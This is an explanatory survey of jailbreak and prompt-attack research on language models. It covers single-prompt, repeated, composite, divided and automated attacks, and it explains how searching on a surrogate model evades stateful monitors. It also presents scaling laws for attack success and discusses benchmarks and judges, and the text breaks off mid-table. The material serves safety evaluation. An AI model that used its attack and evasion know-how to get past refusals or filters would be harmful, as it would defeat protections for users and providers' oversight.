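# Multi-prompt and automated prompt attacks on language models: reliability, cost, transfer and detection

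## What single-prompt, multi-prompt and automated attacks are

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a set of prompts, that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. The simplest jailbreak is a single message typed by hand. Others take hundreds of attempts, often made by a program that keeps whatever worked best and builds on it.

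### How a model learns to refuse

Language models learn to refuse late in training. A model first learns to predict text from a vast scrape of the internet, which includes objectionable material. The developer then trains it on how to answer people. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on harmful queries paired with refusals. Large developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

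For years, safety training aimed to teach models which requests to answer and which to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls that approach brittle. In its example, OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter prompt for the same details. OpenAI therefore changed what training rewards for GPT-5. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer when a request could serve good or bad ends, and left safety about the same on openly malicious requests.

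For every prompt, a model assigns some probability to every possible reply. Refusal training moves probability from some replies to others, so neither method deletes any reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures this shift as the total probability that a model gives to a fixed set of refusals. Training raised that probability for toxic prompts, but also for harmless ones, which at one stage had about a 10% chance of a refusal. A developer who trains harder for refusals therefore loses some useful answers.

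*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same quantity from the attacker's side as the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to a given query shows the unwanted behavior. The paper reports many queries with a probability above zero but below 1%. Some were jailbreak attempts that looked like failures because the model refused nearly every time.

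How much training lowers these chances depends on the method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three small open models in three ways. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a set of 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. Fine-tuning on examples lowered this to 34.3%, and preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, lowered it to 1.2%. But on 2,000 prompts all written as jailbreaks, the best of these Llama models still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time. Only one of the nine trained models gave no harmful answers on the smaller set. It gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the prompts in the larger set and refused 31.6% of the harmless prompts in a test for over-refusal.

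*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis, traces the remaining gaps in models' refusals to two features of training. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions as well as for safety, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its refusal training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

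### The filters around the model

Providers rely on the model to refuse some requests, and they also check its inputs and outputs. In a 2026 post on the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous use), limits on who gets access, safety training and offline monitoring. To build such a classifier, the company writes rules for what content is allowed and disallowed, produces training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them.

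Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier threshold too strict, so the filter also blocks some harmless requests. It calls this zone of blocked harmless requests the "safety margin". The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and later retrained the biology classifier to block fewer benign questions. In the system card released with Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a margin that is still wide, fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

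Combining several defenses makes a model harder to attack. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied an online game in which players try to get a password out of a guarded model. Some players beat three defenses separately: a check for certain words, a second model acting as a checker, and a long protective instruction. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of these players, depending on the version of the game, succeeded when all three were used together. An attack that works on a bare model may therefore fail on a product built around it, so readers need to know which one the researchers attacked to interpret a success rate.

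### One secret word, five attacks

The password game is a convenient way to distinguish the kinds of attack, because the secret is harmless and anyone can check whether the model revealed it. The developer puts a secret word in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages) and tells the model not to reveal it. The attacker can try to extract the word in five ways.

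| Attack | What the attacker sends | With the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt attack | One fixed prompt, once | Asks for the word and takes whatever comes back |
| Repetition with variations | The same request many times, resent or reworded | Asks two hundred times in slightly different words |
| Composite prompt | One prompt that combines two or more techniques | Sets the question inside a story and also asks for an unusual answer format |
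| Divided task | Several turns, or separate requests, each carrying part of the task | Asks for one letter at a time and puts the word together |
| Automated prompt search | Prompts that a program proposes, scores and improves | Lets a program read each reply and write the next attempt from it |

A multi-prompt attack is any attack that uses several prompts, so repetition and division both count. A composite prompt is distinguished by its content, but it is a single message, so an attacker who sends it once has made a single-prompt attack in terms of traffic.

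In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) played this game against 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The secret was a random 16-character code. A single prepared message extracted it from 116 models, nearly a third of those tested. But only an instruction protected the code, and the test did not involve refusal training. Serpa and colleagues warn that a model that leaks the code is not necessarily vulnerable to jailbreaks for harmful content. Their counts show how the forms of attack differ, but are weak evidence of how often each would succeed against refusal training.

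Repeating an attack raises its chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, that chance is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 99% after 500. Resending the same prompt leaves p unchanged, but rewording it changes p and sometimes raises it. Methods such as Best-of-N use both effects. In the OpenRouter study, a later rewording of the opening request succeeded against nine models that had resisted the original.

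The argument for composite prompts is based on mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 basic techniques, which they call primitives. After ruling out invalid pairings, they still had more than 100 million distinct prompts.

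Dividing a task hides the goal because each piece looks innocent, or at least less alarming than the whole. It can also work by gradually committing the model within one conversation. Most attempts in the OpenRouter study were single messages, but one model output the code only in a five-turn conversation.

People who play the password game search for working prompts by hand. The Gandalf data contain 279,675 prompts from 36,286 sessions, an average of nearly eight per session, and players could use each reply to shape the next attempt. In an automated prompt search, a program carries out this process. Serpa and colleagues let an AI agent run alone for about five and a half hours. It chose a target, planned an attempt, saw the reply with the code blacked out and whether the attempt had worked, took notes, and tried again. The agent got the code from 59 of the 110 reachable models that had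 resisted all the researchers' earlier attempts.

After that, a researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations, which produced only one more success, and 50 models never leaked the code. These numbers can't be used to rank the techniques, because each new technique was tried only on models that had resisted the earlier ones, so the agent's 59 models were harder cases than the first 116.

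### The search for a prompt and its later use

An attack has two stages, finding a prompt that works and sending it, which different people may carry out months apart. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a string of words that works on any input can be shared with anyone, and that using it requires no access to the target model's internals. A search of ten thousand attempts may therefore produce one prompt that an attacker sends once. To the provider that receives it, this looks exactly like a single-prompt attack.

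A 2024 contest separated developing attacks from testing them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a reconnaissance phase, in which teams could question the guarded models freely while the secrets were random, followed by an evaluation phase with a fixed secret and a limited, scored number of interactions. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) has a similar division. Language models automatically generate the attackers and defenders for a password game, but each round consists of only one message, one reply and one guess at the password.

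This distinction also determines what counts as automation. Timm and colleagues call an attack dynamic only if it searches against the live target and adapts to the target's replies. By their definition, a prompt that another model rewrote in one pass without seeing any of those replies is static, and so is a follow-up message whose text the attacker fixed in advance.

### Access, queries and success rates

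The target model is the model under attack. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the probability of a given output. An attacker with black-box access can only send messages and read replies. Attackers without white-box access to the target can search for an attack on a surrogate model, which they control, and then try the result on the target.

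A query is one message sent to the target model. Work on a surrogate model uses computing time but no queries, so the target's provider never sees it.

A judge, which may be a person or a model, must also decide whether a reply counts as a success. In the password game, matching a string of characters is enough. Judging a reply to a harmful request is much harder, because the judge has to tell a usable answer from a vague or wrong one, and two judges may disagree about the same reply.

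The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the attack gets the refused output. ASR@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt at request i succeeds with probability p_i, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over all requests. Two models with the same ASR can have different ASR@N. Suppose one model always answers one test request in ten and never answers the other nine, while a second answers each of the ten with a probability of 10%. Both have an expected ASR of 10%, so a study that reports only single attempts would not distinguish them. With ten attempts at each request, the expected ASR@10 is 10% for the first model and about 65% for the second.

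### From trigger words to search programs

Automated search predates the chatbots it is now used to attack. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used it against models that classified text, answered questions about a passage or continued a sentence. Their program searched for triggers, which are words that push a model towards a chosen output when added to its input. It began with filler words, used gradients to estimate which replacements would most raise the probability of that output, swapped them in, and repeated this over many examples. For one model that judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, adding a single word cut accuracy on one class of examples from about 90% to below 1%. The triggers also worked on models that had not been used in the search.

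Other researchers looked for better prompts to measure what models can do, rather than to attack them. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, since another wording might bring out more. They raised accuracy on a test of factual recall from 31.1% to 39.6% by automatically finding and combining better wordings. Similarly, in safety testing, a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse others. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) then used the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues to find prompts for the same purpose. With these prompts, the language model BERT judged the tone of film reviews with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for a prompt written by hand.

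In 2022, researchers began using language models to write attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults), Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot and a classifier judge the replies. The classifier marked 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. When the team trained the question-writing model on that feedback, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. A search for a high score tends to settle on one weakness in this way, which makes it a poor way to find others. People also continued to write attacks by hand, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks by human testers.

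*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined the two lines of work. It extended AutoPrompt's method into GCG, a gradient search for a suffix that makes a chatbot comply. The researchers ran GCG on open models, then reused the suffixes it found on closed commercial ones.

### Who runs the searches

Attackers, evaluators and developers all use these attacks, and their methods overlap almost completely. There is little public evidence about attackers. Nguyen and colleagues cite two real campaigns, an espionage operation in 2025 and attacks on Mexican government agencies in early 2026, in which the intruders got past a model's refusals with role play or persistent reframing. These were multi-prompt attacks, but as described they needed no search program.

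Outside evaluators such as FAR.AI run large batches of prompts to compare companies' safeguards. Developers search their own models for attacks that work before others can find them, as DeepMind did in 2022. Some also accept reports from outsiders, as Anthropic does for possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Academic groups supply many of the attack methods and have recently begun to automate the work of developing them. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received more than 30 published algorithms that search for attack prompts and wrote new algorithms that outperformed them all.

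### Cost, transfer and detectability

An important comparison between single-prompt, multi-prompt and automated attacks is how many queries and how much computing, money and human time each needs. An automated search may use a lot of these resources, but each later use of its result takes only one message.

A prompt transfers if it works on requests or models other than the one it was found for, or still works after a model is updated. The more widely it transfers, the more uses can share the cost of one search. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. Studies set different thresholds for this, and Timm and colleagues require an ASR above 75% in at least one of the domains they tested.

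How easily a provider can detect an attack depends on what it sees. A stateless monitor checks each query alone, while a stateful monitor checks groups of queries together. Two hundred rewordings of one question from the same account form a pattern that a stateful monitor can find, even if no single message stands out. If the attacker searches for a working prompt on a surrogate model and sends only the finished prompt to the target, the provider sees one message and has no pattern to detect.

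## What theory says about finding a prompt that works

An attacker who searches for a prompt assumes that a suitable one exists and that a feasible number of attempts will find it. Theorists have mostly treated these as separate problems. To study existence, they look for conditions under which some input must produce a given output. When they study the number of attempts needed, they start with an attack that sometimes succeeds and calculate how its success rate grows with more attempts.

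### A proof that a prompt exists

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any behavior that training has made rare but not removed, some prompt will bring it out. They score each sentence a model might write from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness, and judge the model by the average score of its sentences. The model's weights stay fixed, so the prompt is the only way to influence it.

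The proof treats the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

The weight w of the bad part may be tiny. Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that the model is trained on text from both rude and polite writers. They also assume that the two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence tends to be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities averages more than some positive number d, however long the text already is. Finally, they assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ after any prompt.

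Given all this, for any small ε there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The guaranteed length of that prompt, in sentences, is

[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d

The proof works like Bayesian updating. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues in the manner of P₋ rather than P₊ are

[w / (1 − w)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If the prompt comes from P₋, each sentence typically multiplies the second factor by at least e^d. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. They reach 1 after about log(1/w)/d sentences, and a few more sentences make the bad part dominate.

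Because of the logarithm, developers gain little by reducing w. Cutting it a thousandfold lengthens the guaranteed prompt by only 6.9/d sentences. For Llama models and two behaviors, Wolf and colleagues estimated that w lay between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and d between 5 and 20. With those values of d, a thousandfold cut adds about 0.3 to 1.4 sentences.

They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text as the prompt. The original model began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, as the fitted curve implied, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviors were a disagreeable manner and hostility to immigration, which are very different from the requests in most jailbreak studies.

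The theorem assumes that a model's distribution is a mixture of two parts, which is a weak assumption because any distribution can be split in two. Its much stronger assumption is that one part stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the other at every length. A model can give some probability to every harmful reply without containing such a part. So the theorem may not apply to a real model, even though refusal training leaves every reply possible. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and a useful answer to a harmful request may need many.

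Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common situations. If the developer adds a protective instruction, the prompt length guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the provider draws n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, that length grows by only log(n)/d sentences. In a conversation, the model's early refusals join the text it is continuing and push the odds back towards P₊, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt. All these lengths are upper bounds and shorter prompts may work, so the result doesn't show that multi-turn attacks are worse in practice.

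In the experiments, the estimated d was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

### Prompts as control inputs

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system into a desired state, to study whether a working prompt exists. The system here is a language model. Part of its input text is fixed, and the controller may add a prompt of at most k tokens. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt would produce. To simplify the analysis, the model always picks its most probable next token, so a prompt either works or doesn't.

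Their theorem gives a condition under which no prompt of k tokens can make a self-attention layer, the component of a model in which tokens exchange information, produce a given output. The layer's output at each position is a sum of contributions from the fixed text and from the prompt. To hit a target exactly, the prompt must cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that points in a different direction from the target. It can't do so if that part is larger than k × c, where c depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the vectors that represent the tokens. The limit grows with prompt length, so longer prompts may reach targets that shorter ones can't. But the theorem covers only one layer, and a full model stacks many of them with other operations in between.

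In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues explored the reachable set by searching for prompts that work. They took 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text and tried to make three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, produce a chosen next token. They used a greedy search for the shortest prompts and the gradient search GCG for longer ones.

Adding at most ten tokens could make the model produce the true next token over 97% of the time. At least 85% of the time, it could also produce any of the 75 tokens the model had ranked likeliest. For targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b was 46%. Some of the least likely tokens became the likeliest after four or fewer added tokens. Among the targets reached, the prompt length needed hardly depended on the starting rank.

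A low initial probability is therefore weak protection. The 46% is a lower bound, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. But the experiment tested only single-token targets. A jailbreak has to steer a whole reply, and every token the model writes changes the state that the prompt was meant to control. Bhargava and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### What existence proofs leave out

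Neither result gives an attacker a practical way to find the prompt. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size Bhargava and colleagues give for Falcon, there are about 10^48 different ten-token prompts. Gradients narrow the search enormously, but an attacker with only black-box access cannot get them from the target model. Wolf and colleagues build their prompts by sampling from P₋, which no attacker can isolate, though their test suggests that an attacker could sample from their own badly behaved model instead.

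The proofs also cover only the model itself, without safeguards such as an outside filter. If a filter always blocks some output, the chance that the product delivers it is zero for every prompt, and reweighting a mixture can't raise that chance. Real filters miss some outputs, but an attacker still needs a prompt that succeeds against both the model and the filter, and neither theorem shows that such a prompt exists.

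Later theory doesn't always address the same question, even when the titles sound similar. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns the best result that any alignment method can achieve with a given base model and reward, which limits training, not resistance to attack. Recent experiments are more relevant. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked a small Qwen model with 10,000 random variants of each of 400 harmful requests. By the stricter of two automated judges, all but five requests succeeded at least once. The five failures don't refute Wolf and colleagues, since a different kind of prompt might work on them, but they do show that an attacker's method can miss a working prompt even if one exists.

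### Repeated attempts with equal chances

If each of N independent attempts succeeds with chance p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the chance of success depends on how N compares with 1/p. The average wait for a first success is 1/p attempts, but when p is small, the chance of having succeeded by then is only about 63%. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts and a 99% chance about 4.6/p. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives about 1/p as the number of prompts needed for almost certain success, which is too low.

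ASR@N averages the formula over many requests. If every request had a 5% chance of success per attempt, ASR@100 would be 99.4%. Real requests have different chances, and for a given average chance, this variation always lowers ASR@N when N is above 1. Easy requests succeed early and gain little from further attempts, while requests with tiny chances keep failing. The chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal chances is higher than its value at the average chance.

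The same inequality applies to different wordings of one request. If some wordings work better than others and the attacker doesn't know which, sending a hundred fresh wordings once each is at least as likely to succeed as sending one random wording a hundred times, because the single wording may be a bad one.

### Requests with unequal chances

Predicting ASR@N requires knowing how the chance of success varies across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have chances close to zero.

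Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the exact share of requests on which all N attempts fail:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the second fraction approaches N^(−α), which leaves a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

After N attempts, the requests for which no attempt has succeeded are mostly those with a per-attempt success chance below about 1/N. If these chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests, the share of such requests is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

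The difference from the equal-chances formula is large. The table compares two sets of requests, both with an average chance of 5% per attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 5% | Chances follow Beta(0.2, 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 80% |

In the Beta case, about 35% of the requests have a chance of success below one in a thousand per attempt, so they take many attempts. With α at 0.2, halving the remaining failures takes 32 times as many attempts. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a larger α makes failures shrink faster, which contradicts their remark that a small α means rapidly growing risk.

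ASR@N measures the success of an attacker who wants an answer to a particular request. An attacker who will accept any harmful output can pick a new request at random for each attempt. Each attempt then has the average 5% chance of success, and the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%, even in the Beta case. A provider could therefore measure an ASR@100 of 49% even though 100 such attempts would almost certainly produce a jailbreak.

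### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

In practice, the model can be used to predict the results of large attacks from small tests. Feng and colleagues fit α and β to all requests together, then take the measured ASR@100 and multiply the failure rate by (100/1,000)^α to predict ASR@1000. Estimating each request's chance p from its own results and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives too low a forecast, because a request that failed 100 times out of 100 gets p = 0 and is treated as impossible for any N.

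They tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, using three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. The Beta model's forecasts from 100 attempts missed ASR@1000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one test on Llama, where the true rate was 88.0%, the Beta model predicted 88.9% and the obvious method 65.4%.

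Inverting the same formula gives an estimate of how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases where 95% success actually took 484, 320 and 223 attempts, forecasts based on 200 attempts gave about 466, 382 and 197. These relative errors are larger than those for the success rate itself, because the curve is nearly flat at high success rates, so a small error in the rate produces a large error in the number of attempts.

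The attack that works best on the first attempt may not be the best for an attacker who tries repeatedly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better on one attempt than random changes to the request's text, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth attempt. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the suffixes on 75.2%. The power law predicts this faster growth, since the fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the suffixes.

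The Beta assumption fits the data only fairly well. Nine of the twelve combinations passed a statistical test of fit, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the misfits to too many requests with chances near 0 or 1.

A Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a share π of requests can never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks the answer, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with this plateau. But 100 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of one in 100,000, so the forecast of a plateau depends on an assumption that a small test can't check.

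### Biroli's objection to the power law

Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant. In Biroli's model, which borrows from the physics of glass, a refusal is a barrier that an attempt must cross. Each request has an effective barrier height E, and an attempt succeeds on average with probability e^(−E). The heights follow a normal distribution across requests, so the success probabilities follow a log-normal distribution.

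The barrier has one part that is fixed for each request and another that varies with the wording. The varying part matters less when the model samples its replies more randomly. Five parameters describe both parts, but ASR@N with one reply per wording depends, to a close approximation, only on the barrier's average height and the spread of its heights.

Under a log-normal distribution, far fewer requests have a chance of success very close to zero than under a Beta distribution, so the hardest requests run out faster. As a result, the local exponent, which is the percentage by which the remaining failures shrink when N grows by 1%, keeps rising roughly in proportion to log N.

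Biroli measured the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with 400 requests and 10,000 variants of each. The rate was 0.33 at N = 30 attempts, 0.63 at N = 300 and 0.89 at N = 3,000. Under the stricter judge, it was 0.13, 0.37 and 0.65. Under both judges, the rate rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, as the log-normal model predicts.

A rising exponent doesn't by itself refute the Beta model, because the exponent in the exact Beta formula also rises at first. It is roughly αN/(N + β), which settles at α only when N is much larger than β. When the average chance of success is low, β can be large, and the exponent can keep rising until N is very large.

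Comparing the models' forecasts gives better evidence. Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 variants and predicted the share of requests for which no variant would have worked after up to 10,000 variants. Across two Qwen models and three ways of labeling success, the barrier model was typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, and the Beta model by 1.25 to 1.94. On the smaller Qwen model with the more lenient judge, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 variants.

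The results of Feng and colleagues show a trace of the same problem. Nine of their twelve forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low, two were too high and one was exact, and they list this bias as unexplained. A slowly rising exponent would produce it. The bias is small at 1,000 attempts but matters more in extrapolations to 100,000, where assuming a constant exponent would understate the attacker's success.

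In the barrier model, if the average barrier height stays the same, a wider spread of heights makes a language model weaker against a few attempts, because more requests are easy. It also makes the model stronger against very many attempts, because more requests are extremely hard. A developer who tests only single attempts would see only the first effect.

Biroli's evidence is narrow, though. The models tested have 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main attack adds random noise to the target's internal encoding of the prompt, which requires white-box access. Randomly changing characters instead gave the same kind of distribution but with different parameters, so a forecast for one attack can't be used for another. Biroli did not test paraphrases or other changes that affect a prompt's meaning.

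### A law with an exponential end

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that strong attacks follow a different law, in which the share of failures after N attempts is approximately

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν plays the same role as α in the Beta model. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the new exponential term eventually reduces failures faster than the power law does. With μ at 0.001, the exponential term cuts failures by only 10% at N = 100 but divides them by about 22,000 at N = 10,000.

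In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder and colleagues compared ordinary harmful requests with requests that included an adversarial string found by automated search. Failures fell slowly, as a power law, without the string. When the string was added, failures departed clearly from a power law for the small model Llama-3.2-3B but stayed close to one for the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5. They also report similar trends in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

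They explain the difference with a model borrowed from spin glasses, a class of disordered magnets. Possible replies form clusters, some of which count as unsafe, and the added string acts like a magnetic field that pulls the model towards those clusters. A weak pull leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request a minimum chance of failure, which is exactly the condition for a positive μ.

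Biroli offers a more mundane explanation for an exponential end. A benchmark has a finite number of requests, so one of them is the hardest. Once all the others have succeeded, the remaining failures depend on that request alone and shrink as (1 − p)^N, where p is its chance of success per attempt and N is the number of attempts. Any finite benchmark in which every request can succeed must end this way, whatever distribution the requests came from. For the smaller Qwen model and the more lenient judge, the exponential part began at around 100 attempts. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, this part began later for larger subsets.

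This shows that a finite benchmark can produce the bend, but not that it produced the one Halder and colleagues saw. Biroli's attacks were random perturbations, while Halder and colleagues used optimized strings. A string that raises every request's chance of success would also make the hardest request likely to succeed in fewer attempts, so both explanations predict an earlier bend under a stronger attack.

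### Data that could settle the dispute

The three models make different predictions for the local exponent at large N, so a big enough experiment could separate them.

| Model | Requests with chances near zero | Local exponent as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Many, with a share that follows a power law | Levels off at α |
| Biroli | Few | Rises slowly, roughly with log N |
| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | None below a minimum chance | Rises in proportion to N, as ν + μN |

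The most useful step would be to add requests, because at high N only a handful of the few hundred requests remain unbroken, and the shape of the curve depends on those few. If the exponential end of the curve comes from the finite benchmark, it should move to larger N as the number of requests grows, as it did in Biroli's subsets. It should stop moving if strong attacks give every request a minimum chance of success. Researchers would have to run this test with the optimized strings that Halder and colleagues used, on the same target models, with thousands of requests and at least 10,000 attempts at each.

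People would also need to read the apparent successes on the hardest requests, because a judge that wrongly flags a small share of safe replies makes every request seem to have at least a small chance of success. In Biroli's human check of the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 replies that the lenient judge alone had flagged were harmful. An exponential end under that judge may therefore be partly due to the judge's errors.

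Choosing between the Beta and log-normal models mostly requires a larger number of attempts, N, which must far exceed the fitted β so that the Beta model's own early climb is over. Testing larger models would also help, because Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive models of the time, such as GPT-5.2, and Biroli used only small open models.

### Why these laws don't cover searches that learn

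All three laws assume that each request has a fixed distribution of chances and that attempts are independent, so the hundredth attempt is no better informed than the first. A search with feedback breaks this assumption on purpose. If p_t is the chance that attempt t succeeds given that all earlier ones failed, the chance of success within N attempts is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

The chance of success then depends on how p_t changes as the search adapts. Suppose p_t starts at 1% and gains one percentage point after each failure. The chance of success within ten attempts is about 43%, compared with under 10% if p_t stays at 1%. A search can also get stuck on an unpromising approach, in which case p_t falls and independent attempts would have done better. An evaluator can't tell from the spread of chances at the first attempt whether p_t will rise or fall.

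Biroli therefore excludes iterative searches such as GCG from the barrier model. Halder and colleagues use GCG, but their law counts only the replies drawn after the search has produced its string, not the search effort.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, do include searches with feedback. They treat each attack as an optimization with a computing budget and measure progress by the amount of computation used. They then fit a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to the results. This gives different kinds of attack a common scale, but unlike the formulas for independent attempts, the curve isn't derived from a model of how likely each attempt is to succeed.

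## How researchers decide that an attack has succeeded

Researchers estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds from a judge's verdicts on a set of test requests, so the measured success rate depends on the requests and the judge as well as on the attack. A judge's errors also affect the success rate for one attempt differently from the rate for a hundred attempts, so comparing the two can mislead even when the same judge scored both.

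### Test sets

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) has a test set of 400 harmful requests, sorted by kind of harm, and a trained classifier that judges the replies. JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) also pairs requests with a judge, which is a language model with fixed instructions. Some studies use only part of HarmBench. Feng and colleagues used 159 of its requests, and other studies use 100, so two success rates reported "on HarmBench" may come from different requests.

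Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read the 160 prompts used in one large comparison of attacks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. Models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, so a high success rate on this set is weak evidence that an attack broke a safeguard.

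Timm and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the test set for FAR.AI's leaderboard. Half of its 360 requests ask for technical information that is harmful whatever reason the user gives. Two outside experts rated each of these, partly on whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has legitimate uses.

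### Kinds of judge

| Judge | What it checks | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | Whether the reply contains a phrase from a list of refusals | Passes replies that neither refuse nor answer |
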